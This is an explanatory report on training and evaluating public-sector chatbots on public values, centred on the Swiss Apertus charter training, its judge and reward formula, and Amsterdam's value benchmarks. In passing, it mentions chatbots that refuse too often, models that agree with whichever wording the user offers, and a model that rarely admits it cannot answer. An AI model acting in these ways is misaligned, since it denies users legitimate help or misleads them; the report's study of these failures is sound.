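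The Modular Pluralism system collected answers from several models trained for particular communities and used another model to summarise them. According to a later paper, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), even one small model can learn to present several defensible views by itself, which would be much cheaper for a public institution to run.

Presenting several views makes answers longer, and someone who wanted advice may feel she got an essay. The developers still have to decide which views are reasonable, and a view they leave out is harder to notice than one that loses a vote. Presenting two sides can also mislead people if the evidence supports only one, as it does on whether the moon landing happened.

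Sorensen and colleagues also describe "distributional" pluralism, where the model gives each answer as often as the population would. In the menu example, 55% of kindergartens would receive menu A and 45% menu B. Developers usually test for this with survey questions, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used sets. Matching the population is useful for finding out what Danes think, but it is a poor basis for advice, because a Muslim kindergarten could receive menu A by chance.

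Finally, the model can decline to take a side. This suits questions such as which party to vote for, and Beltoft and colleagues think a person should often make the decision when a public service faces a high-stakes question. But some people need an answer, such as a cook who has to finish a menu by Monday. If the model refuses too often, people turn to a commercial chatbot that will answer, with values that nobody in the country chose.

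### The case for one national answer

There are good arguments for giving everyone the same answer. Citizens expect equal treatment from the state, and someone whose neighbour got different advice from the same town hall would reasonably ask why. A single answer is also easier to check. Journalists can test it, lawyers can challenge it and the ministry can correct it for everybody at once. With hundreds of local settings, a small community might get a bad answer for years before an outsider noticed.

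A shared public service can also give people something in common. Public broadcasters have long tried to provide news that people of different opinions can trust, and a national model could do something similar. If it gave conservatives and progressives different accounts of the same law, it would weaken the shared understanding they need to argue with each other.

The usual reply is that treating people equally does not always mean treating them identically. Menu A is the same for every child, but some can't eat it. A single answer to a disputed question also tends to be the majority's, whatever the developers intend. *LIVS* (2025), which collected local people's judgements of images of public spaces, concluded that no single fixed model could settle all the conflicts between them. About half of its comparisons ended without a preference for either image, which the project attributes to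 persistent tensions, although some participants may have found the images equally good.

The two sides are closer than they seem. A model can give every citizen the same facts and the same account of the main positions, which is also a single national answer. Settings can then cover what users openly choose, such as language, form of address or diet. Differences in law are no problem either, since Swiss residents, for example, already expect school rules to depend on their canton.

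### Matching the rule to the question

No rule suits every question that people ask a chatbot, so a charter should use several. The table suggests how to assign them.

| Kind of question | Example | Suitable rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | When did France abolish the death penalty? | Check the sources and hold no vote | Experts may be wrong or disagree |
| Spelling | How do you write "I" in Vallader? | Follow the speakers of that variety | Small groups have to do more of the work |
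| Register | Should the chatbot use "tu" or "vous"? | Majority default that each user can change | Some users never find the setting |
| Practical choice | What should a kindergarten serve? | The option that all main groups can accept, with others on request | Many people get their second choice |
| Contested morals | Should a woman give up her job to care for her father? | The main views, in the same words for everyone | Long answers and little advice |
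| Basic rights | May a school punish pupils for speaking Romansh? | A fixed limit that no vote can change | Voters can't easily correct a mistake |

A majority has no special authority over facts, and voters often miss mistakes, so developers should remove wrong answers before anyone compares them.

Majority rule works well for register because someone who dislikes "vous" can change the setting in a few seconds. It does not work well for moral questions, where a narrow majority would be telling everyone else how to live. If developers still need a default, for example because an answer has to begin with one view or the other, they could randomize the order so that no side always comes first.

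The purpose of the chatbot matters as well. Peter and Devlin compare a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote with one that plays a character in a video game. The voting chatbot has to present parties fairly, but the game character can be a stubborn old monarchist, because players know that it is a character and would find a balanced one dull.

Many questions involve both facts and judgements. A Taiwanese pupil who asks whether Japanese rule was good for the island needs facts about railways, schools and executions, but also has to judge how to weigh them. The model can state the facts without hedging and present the judgements as disputed. Someone still has to decide which claims count as facts, and a government could most easily pass off its own opinion as fact when making that decision. Developers should therefore publish how they classify sensitive questions and let the public challenge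 the classification as well as the answers.

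## Training a model on public input and checking the effect

Engineers must turn a charter or a collection of votes into training data or instructions before it can affect a chatbot, and each step can weaken what the public contributed. The Swiss model Apertus is the easiest case to follow because Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the instructions, formulas and settings for its first version.

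### One question on its way through Apertus

Suppose someone asks whether parents should be allowed to keep their daughter out of mixed swimming lessons for religious reasons. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities in Basel could require two Muslim girls to attend. The ruling settled the legal case, but people still disagree about whether the requirement is a good one.

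The team first had to separate contested questions like this from ordinary ones. It used Qwen3-32B, the Alibaba model that later served as the judge, to rate questions from 0, for those with an objective answer, to 3, for those where ideology would shape the core of the answer. The instructions gave a question about parents who take their children out of certain lessons as an example of a 3, so the swimming question would almost certainly have counted as contested. The team then had 72,698 contested questions and requests and 380,537 ordinary ones. They came from existing collections, including the PRISM conversations on values and controversies, and none of these collections was designed to gather questions from Swiss residents.

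Five models from Meta and Alibaba then answered each contested question in character. The characters came from a set of 200,000 descriptions, so one model might have answered as a devout father and another as a swimming teacher. One extra character followed the Swiss charter. An early version of Apertus, taken just after instruction training, added ten answers. Using different characters probably gave the judge a wider range of answers to choose from.

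For the scoring, Qwen3-32B received the whole charter, the question and one answer, and had to reply with a number from 1 to 9. The team did not simply use the most likely number. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the software could average the scores according to how likely Qwen3-32B was to give each one. With a probability of 0.6 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 5, the score is

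0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1

Another answer, with a probability of 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 6, would score 6.6, although 7 is the most likely number for both. The team then had Qwen3-32B compare the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, a method that had done slightly better in a test. Five answers make 10 pairs, compared with 105 for fifteen.

Training used an answer's rank and not the score itself. The team compared each answer with the ten that Apertus had written and calculated a "quantile reward":

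*r* = (number of the ten reference answers that score no higher) / 10

Suppose the ten reference answers scored 5.2, 5.8, 6.0, 6.3, 6.5, 6.6, 6.9, 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8. A new answer that scores 7.1 beats eight of them, so its reward is 0.8. If all ten had scored below 5, a mediocre answer that scored 5 would have earned the full reward of 1. A high reward therefore means that an answer is better than what Apertus usually writes, but the answer may still follow the charter poorly.

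A reward of 0.8 sounds high, but it was too low for training to favour the answer. The published formula aims for this change in an answer's probability:

new probability / old probability = e^(*r*/β) / (β × (e^(1/β) − 1))

The number β limits how far training moves the model, and its average value was about 0.03. At that value, the formula's target is for an answer with a reward of 1 to become about 33 times as likely as before. An answer with a reward of 0.9 becomes only 1.2 times as likely, and one with 0.8 falls to about 4% of its earlier probability. Real training moves the model only part of the way to these targets, but it would still make Apertus less likely to give an answer that had beaten eight out of ten others. What Apertus learns about swimming lessons therefore depends mostly on which answers the judge ranks highest, and the differences between those answers are probably the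 smallest.

### Where residents' views can get lost

Residents approved the charter in the survey, but models made almost all the decisions after that.

Qwen3-32B sorted the questions into contested and ordinary ones, and its mistakes could leave the charter out of the scoring. If it took a contested question for an ordinary one, the answers still included one from the character that followed the charter, but another outside model scored them all without the charter. Volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL gave 800 labels to a sample of questions, and Qwen3-32B agreed with 73% of them. The task was hard for people too, as the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the questions.

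The scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was a version of Meta's Llama trained on 26 million preference pairs, and it scored the answers to 84% of all the questions and requests. Most of these were about topics such as mathematics, where Swiss values make little difference. But the sorting instructions gave "How do you write a professional email?" as an example of minimal sensitivity, and email etiquette differs between countries. If the team treated such questions as ordinary, the preferences in Skywork's training data shaped the answers.

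The weakest point is the test of the judge, Qwen3-32B. The team had the model make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether it gave the damaged versions lower scores. The instructions suggested flaws such as wrong facts, contradictions, missing parts and typing errors, and required each one to be "hard to miss". None of the suggested flaws concerned neutrality, respect for minorities or the preference for local solutions, so a judge could pass the test without knowing the charter. The test also used obvious flaws, while the training depends on small differences among the best answers.

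The technical report's appendix on this stage of training does not compare the judge with Swiss raters. The team could afford to do this by having five residents from different language regions choose between two good answers to each of 200 contested questions. The volunteers who sorted the questions agreed 66% of the time. If residents agreed about as often on the answers, a judge that matched a typical resident 65% of the time would be as good a guide as another resident. A judge that matched only 52% of the time would be little better than a coin toss.

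Schlag states that Apertus is "trained without direct human feedback", but human preferences did reach it indirectly, and few of them can have come from Switzerland. People helped to prepare the data Skywork learned from, and people wrote the PRISM questions. PRISM's participants had also rated the answers they received, but the Apertus team used only their questions and generated new answers for the judge.

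### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The Swiss AI Initiative's model card for version 1.5 lists a "thinking mode", in which the model reasons about a question before answering, and a limit of 262,144 tokens per conversation, four times the previous limit. EPFL and its partners published a technical report after the release, in October 2026.

Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* adds that the new version "strengthens adherence to the Apertus Charter", the new name of the Swiss AI Charter. To confirm this, testers would have to put the same new questions to both versions and score the answers against the same text. Even if the new version scored higher, the cause could be more effective training on the charter or a general improvement in following instructions, including any principles in its system prompt.

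The scoring may have changed as well. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a single judge for the first version, whereas Schlag's slides mention a "diversity" of open models. Using several judges from different companies would make Apertus less dependent on one model's interpretation of the charter. But the judges may all misinterpret it in the same ways, so a comparison with residents would be just as necessary.

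### Training on votes, examples and prompts

Developers can also train on public votes without a charter or a judge. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one. The Swiss team tried DPO for comparison, but used pairs of answers that models had scored. If Swiss residents voted on answers to the swimming question, their choices would affect the model without any interpretation by Qwen3-32B.

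However, DPO only has to widen the gap between the two answers, and it sometimes does so by making both less likely. Suppose the model originally gives the preferred and rejected answers 20% of the time each. After training, it gives the preferred answer 10% of the time and the rejected one 1% of the time. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 89% of the time the model gives some other answer that nobody voted on. DPO did about as well as the Swiss team's own method on the small Apertus model but less well on the large one.

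The Swiss method could use public judgements too, because it needs only a ranking of answers and people can supply one. Residents could hardly rank answers to all 72,698 contested questions, and 1,000 would be only 1.4% of them. Developers could train a scoring program on those rankings and let it score the rest, but its scores would be guesses about what residents think of questions they never saw. The residents' rankings might be more useful for checking the judge.

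Principles can also be added to a model through example answers. Apertus's instruction training used about 4.2 million examples, of which 226 were questions and answers based on the charter. Their effect was probably small, but an organiser could ask residents to write more. Someone who finds clause 7.5 on local solutions too abstract may still be able to write what a chatbot should tell a parent about swimming lessons.

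Finally, developers can put principles in the system prompt. The Apertus team recommends a prompt that includes a summary of the charter. The summary omits clause 3.8, which distinguishes defending fundamental rights from taking partisan positions and is probably the most relevant clause for the swimming question. It also omits the presumption against irreversible steps (5.4). The prompt adds a general instruction to "emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles", which was not in the charter that residents saw.

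The omitted parts of the charter would have fit in the prompt. The whole charter takes up perhaps 2,000 tokens, and even the first version of Apertus could handle 65,536. Operators may prefer a short prompt because it makes each answer cheaper, and a model may follow a few lines more reliably than two pages. But an institution that cites the survey as evidence of public support should use the text that residents approved, or ask them about the summary.

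### How a later user can undo the training

Principles are easiest to remove from the system prompt, but training does not protect them as well as one might expect.

| Route | How public input affects the model | How a later user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator places principles before every conversation | Delete or rewrite the text |
| Example answers | Engineers train the model on answers that follow the principles | Start from the raw model or train on other examples |
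| Votes | Training favours the answers that people chose | Start from an earlier version or train on other votes |
| Charter with a judge | Training favours the answers that the judge ranks highest | Start from an earlier version or repeat the training with another charter |

The Apertus team publishes the raw model, which has had no charter training, alongside the finished one. A developer who dislikes the charter can start with the raw model, but must then train it to hold a conversation, which takes more work than deleting a prompt. A developer who wants to keep the finished model's abilities can train that model further or write a system prompt that contradicts the charter, though the model may not follow the prompt consistently.

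Developers may also have good reasons to remove a principle. EPFL says its researchers used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a set of medical models. Under clause 6.3, Apertus should give background knowledge and not advice on a specific case, which would frustrate a doctor using it as an assistant. The developers of a medical model might well relax this rule, and further training on medical questions could unintentionally weaken other principles.

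Because the code and data are published, another community, such as the canton of Ticino, could replace the charter with its own, have a judge score the answers again and repeat the last stage of training. Users of a closed commercial model cannot do this or check which principles the company used.

A town hall can at least control its own service. It can state which model version it uses, publish the system prompt and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes either.

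### Testing whether public input made a difference

To measure the effect of a charter, developers need a second copy of the model that was not trained on it. Both copies should start from the same version and go through the same number of training steps. If the developers skip the contested questions for the second copy, a difference between the two may come from the extra training rather than from the Swiss principles. They would do better to keep the questions, the answers and the judge, but replace the charter with a single instruction such as "prefer the more helpful answer". They could also train a third copy on another country's charter, to see whether the Swiss one has any distinctively Swiss effect.

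The American experiment with a public charter compared two models in roughly this way, but trained only one model per charter. Training several models per charter would show how much the results vary by chance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no comparison of this kind in their description of the charter training.

The test questions must be new to the model. If Apertus has trained on the swimming question, a good answer to it does not show that the model would handle a father's request to excuse his son from a school trip to a church. The Swiss team already had software that searched the training data for passages that overlapped with standard tests and removed an example if the shared passages made up more than half of a test question. The search found hundreds of translated test problems, including a mathematics problem in English that matched a test question in Urdu because both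 contained the same formula. An ordinary question about values contains no formula, so bilingual people would have to look for translations of it.

Testers should ask each question in several languages, since a model may be neutral in English but take sides in Italian. They should also check the scoring software in each language. In an example from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation software did not flag a threat in a Portuguese dialogue. When the model translated the dialogue into English, as the user had asked, the software's violence score rose by 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale. For Apertus, the main test languages should be German, French, Italian and Romansh, with English and Portuguese added for some of the many residents who speak neither a national language nor a dialect at home.

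The final judgement should come from residents who took no part in the consultation, because people who helped to write a principle may be too kind to a model that repeats it. They would see both copies' answers side by side, in random order and without labels. If 55 out of 100 judgements favoured the copy with the charter, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, too wide to show which copy residents preferred. With 1,000 judgements and the same share, it would be about 3 points. Having five people judge each of 200 questions is better than having 100 people judge each of ten, because ten questions could all happen to suit one copy.

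For each pair of answers, residents should say which one follows the principle better and which one they would rather receive. If they find that the copy trained on the charter follows the principle better but prefer the other copy's answers, the training worked and the charter needs rewriting. If they prefer the charter-trained copy's answers but don't find that those answers follow the principle better, they may just like the style.

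The developers' existing tests do not answer these questions. Their multiple-choice test on Switzerland measures knowledge of topics such as geography and health insurance. The large Apertus model scored 67% on it, behind Llama 3.3 at 74%. The developers also used Qwen3-32B to derive tests for harmful behaviour from the charter, but warned that the results were not endorsed by their safety team and should not be considered exhaustive. These tests also did not measure whether Apertus refused legitimate requests.

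### Scores that depend on the wording

Researchers often measure a model's cultural alignment by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of a country's population. The wording of the questions can distort the result, because a model that tends to agree with the user may accept both "parents should decide about swimming lessons" and "schools should decide about swimming lessons". A tester who asked only one would wrongly report that the model has a firm opinion.

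The Swiss team's sorting task gives an idea of how much wording can matter, although it measured whether models recognise contested questions, not which values they hold. The team tried four versions of the instructions on four models and compared the results with the volunteers' labels. Llama 3.3 agreed with 72% of the labels under one version and 60% under another, while Qwen3-32B ranged from 67% to 73%. Qwen3-32B was the best of the four models under three versions and the worst under the fourth, so a team that had tried only the fourth would have chosen a different model.

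A tester can deal with this by wording every question in several ways and comparing the two copies of the model on each version. The figures in this table are invented and give the percentage of answers that residents consider neutral.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the charter | 52 | 61 | 47 | 58 | 55 | 54.6 |
| With the charter | 57 | 66 | 50 | 62 | 60 | 59.0 |

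The charter raises neutrality with every wording, by 4.4 points on average, but the choice of wording changes the result by up to 16 points. If one team used wording 2 to test the copy without the charter and another used wording 3 to test the copy with it, they would conclude that the charter had reduced neutrality by 11 points. For the same reason, a ministry can validly compare its model's published score with a foreign model's only if both scores come from exactly the same test.

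Open-ended answers need testing as well. A model may select "neither agree nor disagree" in a questionnaire but favour one side when a mother asks for advice. People mostly use chatbots for open-ended requests, so the results for those answers should count for more than the questionnaire results.

### How Amsterdam turned values into tests

Evaluators must turn a value such as honesty into a set of questions before they can score a model on it. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam did this to compare more than 30 models for government work in Dutch. The values came from an advisory board of nine city employees, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer, and no citizens took part.

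Seven of the nine board members rated ten values in a questionnaire. Inclusion scored highest and factual accuracy second, while knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data scored lowest. When the board met to discuss what the values meant, members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. The researchers therefore made honesty a separate value.

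To test honesty, the researchers had models draft Dutch prompts that a chatbot could not properly answer, for example because they contained a false premise or required recent information. The researchers then checked and corrected the prompts by hand and kept 530. Three model judges decided whether each answer admitted the problem. The researchers had chosen this combination of judges because it came closest to human annotators. The Swiss judge still needs to be compared with human annotators in this way.

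The board's discussion changed which models looked best. A city that tested only factual accuracy would have ranked OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, first with a score of 0.76, but the model had the lowest score for honesty (0.14).

The large Apertus model reached the second of five levels for accuracy and the third for honesty, and no model reached a higher level for honesty. The charter may have contributed to the honesty result, since clause 2.5 requires the model to say that an answer is unknown when the evidence is insufficient. But the American model OLMo 2 32B reached the same honesty level without the Swiss charter. Only a comparison with a copy of Apertus that had not received the charter could show whether the clause helped.

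The researchers also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. These users put quality and factual accuracy far ahead of other priorities, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues used this survey mainly to check that they had not missed anything crucial, and recommend giving users' needs more weight in future. Residents who receive the city's letters might care most about something else, such as whether they can understand a letter or reach a human being if it is wrong.

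A test can also miss part of the value it is meant to measure. The board used "inclusion" to mean that a model should treat users consistently whatever their gender, religion or origin. The tests measure whether models rely on stereotypes in short scenarios and whether they discriminate between applicants in simulated hiring decisions. They produce separate scores for age, disability, gender and origin, but none for religion. They also vary the people described in the question, not the person asking it. The researchers could test whether a model treats users consistently by sending it the same request for housing advice under different names and having residents compare the replies.
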